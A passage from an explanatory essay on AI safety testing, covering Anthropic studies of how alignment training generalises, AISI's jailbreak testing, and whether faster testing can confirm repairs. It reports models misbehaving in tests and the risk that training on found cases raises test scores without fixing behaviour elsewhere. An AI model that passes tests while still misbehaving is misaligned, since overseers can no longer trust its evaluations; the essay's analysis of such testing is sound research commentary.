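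Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older Claude models at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training a model on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Other training worked better. A model trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost stopped misbehaving in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself, although giving advice is quite a different task. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

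These results suggest that a model generalises better from reasons than from a list of forbidden acts, but Anthropic hasn't solved the problem. In December 2026, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues wrote, Jack Lindsey of the same company wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on the interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, and had no obvious reason to make Anthropic's training sound worse than it is.

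### Is faster testing enough?

AI companies are fairly well placed to find faults before attackers do, which is one of the three conditions for faster discovery to help. They can test a model before anyone outside has it, and can invite AISI to do the same. If the model runs on their own servers, they can also repair it for everyone at once, whereas many customers take months to install a software patch. They lose these advantages when they publish a model's weights.

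It is less clear that the faults will run out. The rise from minutes to hours in AISI's tests suggests companies have removed many of the easiest jailbreaks. But the possible inputs are practically unlimited, and AISI expects to keep finding jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI has already blocked. The number of old flaws in OpenBSD fell partly because most of its code stayed the same for years. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new model can be worse than the last in some respects, as GPT-6 Astra was in AISI's simulations.

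Model testing does worst at ensuring that repairs are sound. Automated testers can give a developer thousands of new examples of bad behaviour in a day, but if the developer simply trains on them, the model may pass the next round of tests and still misbehave elsewhere. Faster testing could then raise the model's scores more than it improves its behaviour. A developer could ask an outside team to test the model before and after each repair, using cases not used in training, and publish both results. Gray Swan's private scenarios already make part of this possible for everyday cheating. For rare and catastrophic behaviour, nobody yet has a test that can confirm a repair worked.
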